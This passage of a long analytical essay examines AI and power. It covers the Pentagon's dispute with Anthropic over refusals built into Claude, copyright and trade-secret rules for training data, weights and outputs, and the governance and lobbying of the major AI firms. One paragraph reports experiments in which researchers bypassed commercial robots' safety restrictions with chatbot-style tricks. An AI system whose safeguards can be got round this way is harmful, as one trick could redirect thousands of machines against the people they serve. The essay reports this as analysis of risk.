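So far the dispute has favoured the state. Anthropic could refuse the state's terms, and suffered serious harm for doing so, but it could not stop the Pentagon from seeking the same uses elsewhere. Its rivals OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms, although some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A company that was the only one able to supply what the military needed would be in a stronger position, but the government might then try to compel it.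 Officials have already raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry in the interests of national defence.

This counts against the idea that owning AI is enough to rule, but it is less reassuring for everyone else. The public had no direct part in the negotiations, and Anthropic's prohibition on mass surveillance covered only Americans and would last only as long as the company chose to keep it. The restrictions inside Claude resemble the safeguard that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, which is to have AI systems that refuse some orders. The Pentagon considered a supplier that could build in such refusals a security risk. Both positions have merit, since a restriction that blocks an illegal order might also block a lawful one during a battle, and voters did not choose the people who write the restrictions.

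### Maintainers, rivals and citizens' own tools

A ruler with automated forces would still need people. Drones need mechanics, data centres need electricians, and the most advanced chips come from a few factories that depend on suppliers in several countries. Any of these workers could refuse to work, but their refusal would take effect slowly, whereas a soldier who refuses to shoot can stop a massacre the same day. A ruler would also need far fewer technicians than police. Recruiting 200,000 police officers means drawing on much of the population, and many recruits will share its grievances, but a ruler who needs only 2,000 technicians can choose them from loyal supporters and pay them very well. The technicians' leverage could therefore become weak long before full automation ended it.

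Foreign suppliers are harder to select for loyalty. A country that buys its chips or models abroad can lose access to them. This risk limits most governments more than it limits the United States or China. But an embargo would take time to work because machines already in service would keep running.

Automated forces also have a weakness that human ones lack. Perlo and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers bypassed the safety restrictions of commercial robots with the same kinds of tricks that work on chatbots. Opponents who found a trick that worked on one machine might disable or redirect thousands of identical ones at once, whereas they would have to persuade soldiers one by one. The ruler's rivals inside the government could use the same trick, so this weakness makes automated rule less stable but not necessarily more democratic.

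Anyone trying to seize power will usually face rivals with AI systems of their own. If the army, the police and several companies each control separate systems, no one group can easily take over, which is why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want to divide control. Rivalry between countries offers less protection, because a foreign power may deter an invasion but seldom rescues people from their own government.

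Ordinary people can also get some of the technology. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, resistance fighters turned cheap commercial drones into bombers and captured many of the army's bases. The drones helped the resistance most while the army was slow to adopt them. The army then bought more drones and jamming equipment and recovered some of the ground.

Citizens can also use AI to document abuse. The Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence from Syria's civil war, has more video than any team of volunteers could watch, so it has worked with developers of image-recognition software to search the collection for cluster munitions, which most countries have banned. Fake videos make this work harder because officials can more easily dismiss a real recording as a forgery. Even a recording accepted as real depends on other people to have an effect, such as a court that will hear the case,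 voters who can remove the people responsible, or soldiers who see it and refuse to obey the next order.

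## Who legally owns AI models and what they produce, 2018–2026

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it controlled Claude, but the law has separate rules for the works a company trains a model on, the model's weights, the computers that run it, the text and images it produces, and the discoveries people make with it. Someone can have strong rights over one of these and none over another. A shareholder in an AI company does not directly own any of them.

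### Training data

Copyright covers the particular words, pictures and music in which people express facts and ideas, but not the facts and ideas themselves. A company has to copy works to train a model on them, and in the United States it can defend itself by showing that this copying was "fair use". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2025), courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the company copied, and the effect on the work's market. Copying for a new, "transformative" purpose is more likely to be fair.

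Two federal judges in California applied this test to chatbots in June 2025, two days apart. According to a summary in Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025), Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought, but not to build a permanent library of pirated ones. Alsup rejected the objection that Claude might help people write competing books, reasoning that teaching schoolchildren to write has the same effect.

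In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching a child to write, because a child cannot then produce endless books in seconds. He wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases, because models can flood the market with works that compete with the originals, a harm lawyers call "market dilution". A famous biography of Lyndon Johnson might keep selling, but lesser-known ones would lose sales. Meta still won, because the thirteen authors who sued presented no evidence of dilution.

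Even Chhabria's view would not give authors much power over AI companies. He expected a company that lost such a case to pay for a licence, and to stop using the works only if it couldn't or wouldn't pay. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books. It expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, and $100 million is about 0.02% of the lower figure.

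Anthropic settled the claim over its pirated books for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, and the company will pay about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement sets no precedent for other companies, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. It also gives the authors no share of Claude's future income and no say in how Anthropic uses the model.

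The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. The case concerned ROSS Intelligence, whose search engine was designed to let lawyers search court opinions by asking questions in plain language. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos and took many of the questions from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. They copied thousands of headnotes, the short summaries that Westlaw's editors write of the legal points in each opinion. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the Third Circuit that this was not fair use, because ROSS used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

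ROSS's system only returned passages from existing opinions, so the decision leaves the question open for chatbots, which write new text. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) also criticises the court's handling of "merger", the rule that nobody can own a phrase if there are few other ways to state the same idea. The decision favoured Thomson Reuters, a large company that had trained its own AI search on the same headnotes, over ROSS, a start-up that had shut down in 2021. Strong rights over training data can protect authors from AI companies, but they can also protect established owners from new competitors.

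The largest American case, a dozen lawsuits by authors, the New York Times and others against OpenAI and Microsoft, is still pending before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the parties asked Stein in September to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and that in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Among creators, actors' and writers' unions support the plaintiffs, while Authors Alliance supports OpenAI. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, explains that the group fears a rule against market dilution would spread beyond AI and restrict authors who build on one another's work.

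The briefs also differ on whether AI companies could pay for what they use. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that robust markets for training licences already exist. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, calls licensing at the scale of the internet impossible. Both may be right, since a company can negotiate with a few hundred publishers but not with everyone who has ever posted on a forum. A ruling that required licences might therefore bring money to large publishers and very little to most of the people whose writing trained the models.

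Other countries have different rules for training AI on copyrighted works. EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for data mining unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable way. It also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research, but a company can avoid British law by training its models elsewhere. China's 2023 rules for public AI services require developers to use lawful sources and respect intellectual property, but don't specify when commercial training needs a licence.

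### Collective bargaining over data

A single author has almost no bargaining power over a company that trains a model on ten million books, because leaving out one book makes no noticeable difference. Together, the authors have much more, because the model would be much worse without all their books. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) therefore proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users bargain through organisations that represent large groups of them, much as workers do through unions.

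Vincent and colleagues argue that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and the people who produce it earn little unless something limits copying. Copyright is one such limit. Another has been the difficulty of extracting useful insights from large numbers of documents, but AI now makes this easy. The profits then go to whoever has the computers and customers to exploit information on a large scale. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", one or a few organisations end up with nearly all the money, information and market power.

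Under the plan, data producers would first pool their data and make it hard for AI companies to get it any other way. Researchers would develop methods to estimate how much each body of data improves a model. A trusted organisation would then negotiate payment, limits on what the company could do with the model, and requirements to report on its use. Some AI users might join too, since their conversations are also valuable training data.

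Competition law is one obstacle, because independent sellers who agree on a price can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want governments to make clear that such organisations are legal. Music offers a precedent in ASCAP, which has sold licences collectively for American songwriters since 1914 and has operated under a competition settlement with the government since 1941. No comparable body existed for books when Meta tried to license them, and Meta found that individual authors, rather than publishers, usually held the training rights.

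The plan also depends on the pending lawsuits. If training on published work is fair use, authors can withhold only unpublished or paywalled work. Companies already have copies of much of the older material, and models increasingly learn from data that other models generate. Data gives people political leverage only while they can withhold it and companies still need it, so producers probably have more bargaining power now than they will later. Some people argue that AI companies owe the public a share because they built their models on common knowledge, but existing law creates no such obligation.

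### Model weights

It is unclear whether anyone can own copyright in a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. American copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose the data and write the training program, but the program sets the weights automatically. Developers have still claimed copyright. After the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, Meta used copyright notices to have copies removed from the web, but no court ruled on whether its claim was valid.

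Weights may contain works that belong to other people. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues* reports the Copyright Office's view that a model can contain a copy of a work it has memorised. European courts have reached different conclusions. In November 2025, England's High Court ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used in its training, because its weights did not store them. A week later, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics.

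Developers can rely more on trade secrecy. American law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The information can be written by a human or calculated by a program, so model weights kept behind passwords and guards easily qualify. The developer can sue an employee who copies them and a rival who buys them knowing they were stolen. Protection has no fixed end, whereas a patent usually lasts twenty years and requires the inventor to publish how the invention works.

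Contracts fill many of the gaps. Employees promise not to disclose the weights, and customers promise not to extract them. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and secrecy no longer protects the weights once they are public. If a thief posted weights on the internet, the developer could sue the thief but might be unable to stop millions of other people from using them.

Britain and the EU protect trade secrets in much the same way. In 2025, a Beijing court went further and used unfair-competition law to protect the structure and weights of a model that turns photographs into cartoons. A developer that publishes its weights gives up secrecy but can still set conditions in a licence. If the weights have no copyright, those conditions may not bind someone who got a copy elsewhere and never accepted them.

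### Computers

Ownership is clearest for the computers, because chips and servers are ordinary property in all four places, although in China the state or a rural collective owns the land beneath them. Most people who use AI own none of this equipment and have only a contract for access to it. Since September 2025 EU law has required cloud providers to make switching to a competitor easier, but this helps customers only if a competitor has spare capacity. The owner of a data centre can switch off a customer's account without going to court, whereas a developer may need years of litigation to prove copyright infringement.

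### Thaler's cases and the rules on outputs

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has tried in many countries to have a machine legally recognised as an inventor. In 2018 he filed patent applications in Europe for a food container and a flashing light, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor, and he later applied elsewhere. South Africa, which does not examine whether inventions deserve a patent, granted one in 2021. The United States, Britain, Australia and the European Patent Office all refused because they require the inventor to be human.

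Thaler also argued in Britain that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS, just as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The UK Supreme Court rejected this in December 2023 because the rule about calves applies to physical things, not ideas, so owning a machine is not enough to own what it invents. Germany's highest civil court compromised in 2024 by accepting an application that named Thaler as the inventor and mentioned that he had used DABUS.

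Thaler's copyright case concerned a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". His application listed another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as the only author and Thaler as its owner, according to Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic*. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture, and he lost at two levels of court. The appeals court noted in March 2025 that the Copyright Act measures protection from the author's death and lets an author's widow or children inherit rights, which makes sense only for people. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). It could still take up the question in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

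Thaler insisted that no human had contributed to the picture, so his defeat does not show how much of a contribution is enough. The Copyright Office holds that writing prompts does not make someone an author, because the user does not control how the machine carries them out. The office compares the user to a client who gives an artist general directions. A person can own the parts they write themselves, and a creative selection or arrangement of AI material. For one graphic novel, the office protected the text and layout but none of the AI-made pictures. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the office has registered more than 7,000 works whose applicants disclaimed the AI-made parts.

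EU copyright law also requires a work to be a person's own intellectual creation. British law, by contrast, has since 1988 given copyright in a computer-generated work without a human author to whoever made the arrangements for creating it. In 2024 the government suggested abolishing this rule. A Beijing court ruled in 2023 that a man owned the copyright in an AI-generated portrait of a woman because he had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. Other Chinese courts have refused protection where the user could not show much creative effort.

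Under American patent law, the inventor is the person who conceived the idea in complete and workable form. Guidance the US patent office issued in November 2025 treats AI as a tool like laboratory equipment, so a person who uses it can be the inventor if they conceived the invention. Patent offices in Europe and China also require a human inventor. But patent offices see only the application and seldom check who had the idea, so people may obtain many patents for inventions that came mostly from AI. A competitor could later challenge these patents and demand to see the inventor's conversations with the AI.

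### What users' contracts allow

AI companies generally let their users keep the outputs. OpenAI's terms transfer to the user all the company's rights in an output, "if any". A company cannot transfer a copyright that does not exist. The user can sell an AI-written report but may be unable to stop someone else from copying it.

The same terms forbid customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's, and Anthropic and Google impose similar restrictions. A developer can cheaply copy some of a model's abilities, without access to its weights, by training another model on its answers, which is known as distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A company whose model is copied this way can close the accounts and sue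 for breach of contract, but copyright offers it little protection if the model's answers have no human author.

These restrictions are awkward for companies that trained their models on other people's work without permission. OpenAI can require every customer to agree to a contract, but an author who publishes a novel on the web cannot require this of every reader. If courts decide that training is fair use, AI companies will be able to train on almost everyone's published work while using contracts to stop others from training on theirs.

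### Two disputed discoveries

Nobody can own a mathematical theorem, because copyright covers only the words of a proof and patent law excludes mathematics as such. This became important in September 2026, when OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

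The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI denied seeing that work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but the company said his prompts could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which used AI heavily and needed no outside force.

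Even if Buckmaster is right, he may have no property claim. An unpublished method can be a trade secret, but mathematicians usually discuss their work with colleagues without asking them to sign confidentiality agreements. His agreement with OpenAI might limit what the company could do with his prompts, but it would not cover what OpenAI's staff heard from other people. Credit depends on the customs of mathematicians, who can't inspect what a private model learned or what its operators told it.

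The second dispute could involve actual property. Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and discovered an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the agents' search. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read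 them.

American law does not allow patents on DNA as it occurs in nature, but does allow patents on engineered versions and new uses. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did, so it would have been hard to show that they were useful. If someone finds a use, the patent will normally go to the first inventor to file. Another inventor can object that the applicant got the idea from them, but would have to prove how the idea reached the applicant. If it had passed through a model, only the company that runs the model would have the records.

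In Europe, with few exceptions, an invention can't be patented if it became public before the application, so an AI company's announcement could prevent a slower team of researchers from patenting its own idea. No one has shown in either dispute that an AI company took anyone's work. But in both, the company owned the model and held most of the evidence, and the scientists had to rely on its account.

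### A drug candidate found with a rented model

Suppose a chemist at a small biotechnology company rents a model for $200 a month. She uploads her laboratory results and asks for a molecule that blocks a particular enzyme. The model suggests fifty. She picks one and replaces part of it that she expects to be toxic, and the new molecule works in mice. Under American law, the claims would look roughly like this:

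| Part | Who can claim it | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the model's training data | Authors and publishers, but only against the developer | Copyright, unless training is fair use |
| The model's weights | The developer | Trade secrecy and contract |
| The computers | The owner of the data centre | Ordinary property |
| The chemist's laboratory results | Her company | Trade secrecy, if the developer has to keep them confidential |
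| The model's written answer | Her company, though others may be free to copy it | The developer's terms |
| The molecule | Her company | Patent, with the chemist as inventor |
| Results of trials in patients | Whoever pays for the trials | Drug regulation |

The patent depends on her change to the molecule. To conceive a new chemical, an inventor must have its specific structure in mind and know how to make it. If she had copied the model's first suggestion, perhaps nobody would count as the inventor, and the molecule could be unpatentable. Her employment contract almost certainly gives any patent to her company.

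The scientists whose research on the enzyme was in the model's training data get nothing from the drug, because copyright does not cover their findings. The developer gets $200 a month unless it has negotiated a share of the profits. It could negotiate a share with future customers, or stop renting out its best model and look for drugs itself. Its model might also give another customer the same molecule, and that customer could apply for a patent first.

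Her company may need a larger partner to pay for trials, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. American regulators protect a drug with a new active ingredient from most generic copies for five years, even if it has no patent. So a firm that can afford the trials can earn a good deal from a molecule that has no legal inventor.

### Whether unprotected outputs spread power

If nobody can own what AI produces without human help, everyone can benefit from it to some extent, and AI's owners may have less to sell. People can republish AI-made pictures and build on OpenAI's proof without paying anyone, and low prices for copied designs would help consumers.

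But weak protection can also mean that the public learns less. A company that cannot patent a better way to make batteries has a reason to keep it secret, whereas a patent would have required it to publish the method. Even if the method became public, people would need a factory to use it. Vincent and colleagues similarly argue that models anyone can download may not reduce the concentration of power much if the best private models stay ahead, or if people need a lot of capital to profit from the open ones.

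Much of what AI produces also has little value to anyone who copies it. Suppose a company charges $50 to draft a contract for a particular client. A rival could lawfully copy a million of these contracts and still not have the one the next client needs. The model's owner earns money by producing new work on demand, so it would lose little if its old contracts were free to copy.

A rival can gain some of an AI model's abilities by training its own model on enough of the first model's outputs, a practice called distillation. The licence for DeepSeek's January 2025 model lets anyone do this. A country or university that could not afford to develop a leading model from scratch can use such outputs to build a good one, though it still needs computers to run it. Companies' restrictions on distillation therefore matter more for the distribution of power than whether AI-made pictures have copyright.

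### Whether an AI system can own property

An AI system cannot own anything in the United States, the EU, Britain or China, because the law does not recognise it as a person. Companies are not human either, but legislatures have given them the right to hold property and make contracts. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a similar status for the most advanced robots, but the EU never adopted it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person.

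Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and people would own. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts, and be sued. Every official act would need a digital certificate. The human owner would give the first certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers to other AI systems. If something went wrong, a court could trace the act to the A-corp and its owner.

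Arbel and colleagues want AI systems to have something to lose. If a court could take away the computing power a system needs to pursue its goals, the system would avoid breaking the law and would be careful about which other systems it trusted with the certificate. They do not base the proposal on AI having feelings or deserving rights.

Legally, an A-corp's profits would belong to its human owners, so shareholders could still form an aristocracy in a world full of A-corps. But the AI manager would control the money day to day, and the owners could lose control of the business in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

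## Who controls the leading AI companies and what political power it gives them, 2019–2026

Shareholders in the leading AI companies have already given up most of their control to founders and trustees. The public can buy shares in Google, Meta and, since November 2026, Anthropic, but these shares give them almost no influence over what the companies do.

### Meta, Google and xAI

Most companies give every share one vote. Meta also has a second kind of share with ten votes, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds nearly all of these. His position is very close to that of a founder who owns 13% of a company's shares, each with ten votes, while everyone else's shares have one vote. For every 100 shares, that founder has 130 votes and the others have 87, which gives the founder 60% of the votes.

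If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder has a majority of the votes when 10*x* > 1 − *x*, where *x* is the founder's fraction of all shares. This requires *x* > 1/11, or about 9%. A founder with 13% could therefore sell almost a third of their shares and keep a majority of the votes. Meta's outside shareholders have repeatedly supported a proposal to give all shares equal votes, and Zuckerberg has defeated it each time.

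Google's parent company, Alphabet, also has shares with ten votes each and others with none. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up their executive posts in 2019 but kept just over half the votes.

Elon Musk merged xAI with his social network X in 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes, according to a regulatory filing from before that purchase. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Musk remained in control.

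Investors could refuse to buy such shares, but they seldom do. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share. Buyers who gave up votes have done well on average. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have lagged by 2.4.

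### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The non-profit's board kept legal control, and in November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

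The staff won because OpenAI could not replace them. If AI did the company's research, the board could ignore the employees, and legal control would matter more than it did in 2023.

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. These percentages have probably changed, because OpenAI has raised more money since. Altman received no shares, so he runs the company without owning a significant part of it.

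The foundation appoints every director of the company. It can also stop the release of a model, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an assessment by critics of the reorganisation. The critics add that the foundation is not alone in being able to dismiss directors. But nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so they largely supervise themselves. One exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the foundation's board.

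The foundation also has a financial reason to want the company to grow. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making the foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of the stake's value.

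OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). At the same time, Altman published a post arguing that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI (Business Today, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*). He has since postponed the listing until 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

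### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic went public in November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). These shares have one vote each, but together they can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote. The other 50.1% belongs to a single share, held jointly by the seven founders. That share earns no profits, and issuing new stock cannot dilute it. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic calls its governance structure "novel" and warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

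Anthropic's founders do not control the whole board. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic argues that the law lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them answer to anyone for doing so, and it created the trust to fill that gap.

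The trustees do not answer to the public either. They choose their own successors and can serve any number of one-year terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees, who have special shares for certain votes, agree with them. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. The founders' share lapses once the group that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

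Anthropic's founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, and each has promised to give away 80% of their stake. Doing so would reduce their combined stake to about 2% but still leave them with at least 50.1% of the general vote.

| Company | Who chooses most of the board | Their share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% |
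| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Roughly a tenth |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk | About 42% before SpaceX bought xAI |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's eight directors | None personally through the foundation, which had 26% in October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Four trustees, whom the founders and employees can overrule | None for the trustees, roughly a tenth for the founders |

The table covers 23 people, counting all seven of Anthropic's founders. Harrington's law would have kept at least 5,000 landowners in an England of five million people. But these 23 do not form a single group. Musk has sued OpenAI, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to compete with it, and the trustees and foundation directors, unlike Harrington's landowners, have legal duties to a public purpose.

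### Partners and suppliers

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, and neither can vote on general matters. Both also have influence because Anthropic rents computers from them. Anthropic's contracts with suppliers set out when it can draw on promised loans and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner points out that these rights do not prove that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

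When Anthropic went public, seven companies bought another $26 billion of its non-voting shares in a private sale. Five of them were already selling it chips or computing capacity. Google paid about $10 billion, and the financing it had agreed to provide later fell by the same amount. Google is now Anthropic's competitor, supplier, financier and part-owner. If Anthropic takes a customer from Google, 13.4 cents of each dollar of profit it earns from that customer belong to Google's shareholders. That slightly weakens Google's incentive to compete for the customer.

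Microsoft also gains whichever company wins. It was one of the seven buyers, and it owns a large part of OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 11% of Microsoft's total. The number of AI developers therefore makes them look more independent than they are. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) makes the same point about customers, who may choose among several models that all run in the same company's data centres or on the same manufacturer's chips.

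### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, two of the three people behind the A-corp proposal, argue that AI is not a natural monopoly, which is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several could. Water supply is the usual example of a natural monopoly, because a second network of pipes would double the cost without supplying more water.

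An AI company pays to develop a model once and can then serve any number of customers, somewhat as a water company can after laying pipes. Unlike a water company, it also has large costs that grow with its sales, because each customer uses computing power. The number of companies that can survive depends on how these two kinds of cost compare. Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on AI and running the models costs $100 billion, which leaves $100 billion for development. If each company must spend $20 billion a year to keep up with the best models, the market has room for at most five companies. If each must spend $60 billion, it has room for only one. A price war would leave less money for development and so reduce the number further.

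In 2026 the market still had room for several leading AI companies. Being first did not protect OpenAI, which Anthropic had overtaken on revenue by August, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). Prices have also fallen fast. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 and 7 cents two years later. The best models that anyone can download, mostly Chinese, are some months behind the best private ones. A company that charges too much for an ordinary task therefore risks losing customers to a free model, and can charge a high price only for what free models cannot yet do.

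Skilled people changing jobs have both concentrated AI knowledge in rich companies and spread it to new ones. In 2025 Meta spent about $14 billion on 49% of the data company Scale AI, largely to recruit its chief executive, and few other companies could afford that. But former OpenAI employees also took what they knew with them when they founded Anthropic in 2021.

The argument against Goldstein and Salib is that development costs may grow faster than sales. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion in the future, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That includes $417 billion in leases that have yet to begin, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Companies have to order chips and electricity years ahead, which favours those that investors already trust. Marciniak describes a cycle in which more computing power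 leads to better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more computing power.

AI that improves AI could speed up this cycle. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to achieve this, with a warning that its business will lose to rivals if it fails. So even if Goldstein and Salib are right about the market of 2026, they could be wrong about a later one in which rivals can no longer close a lead of a few months.

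The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between AI developers and between states would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took further precautions. Even companies that compete fiercely for customers can want the same laws.

### Lobbying and the 2026 midterms

AI companies try to influence those laws directly. Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Much of the argument that year was about a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Several technology companies and investors wanted a single national policy instead of fifty state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill, after governors and attorneys general from both parties had objected.

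After losing in the Senate, the industry's allies turned to the president. In December 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. This gave them less than a win in the Senate would have, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it did not require a majority in Congress.

Some AI owners also tried to change who sat in Congress. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It backs candidates who favour light national regulation, and it raised $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, in February 2026. Meta put $65 million into its own committees for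 state elections.

The early results were mixed. In the Illinois primaries in March, Leading the Future spent heavily on two Democrats trying to return to Congress. Melissa Bean won and Jesse Jackson Jr. lost. In North Carolina, a committee linked to Public First Action supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly survived a challenge from the left. Many other groups also spent on these races, so it is unclear how many votes the AI money changed.

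Larger sums have failed too. Musk and groups linked to him spent more than $20 million on the April 2025 race for one seat on Wisconsin's supreme court, and his candidate lost by about ten points. Voters knew who was paying, and the winning side made Musk a central issue in its campaign.

Election results may also miss the main effect of the money. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a candidate for the Senate in California, and about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Both lost. A legislator who remembers those races may drop a bill that AI companies dislike before the companies have spent anything to stop it.

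AI owners could afford to spend far more. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its public share sale, not counting an option for extra shares, which is 650 times what Leading the Future raised in 2025. The company needs that money for computers, but its founders and early investors have large fortunes. The split between Anthropic and the donors to Leading the Future gives candidates some protection while it lasts, because a candidate who offends one side can look to the other for help, though it would not protect a candidate whom both sides opposed.

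### Social platforms and newspapers

Four of the people in the table above also control platforms that reach voters. Zuckerberg controls Facebook and Instagram, Musk controls X, and Page and Brin together control Google Search and YouTube through their shareholder votes. All four could favour some political content on these platforms without using a chatbot to persuade anyone.

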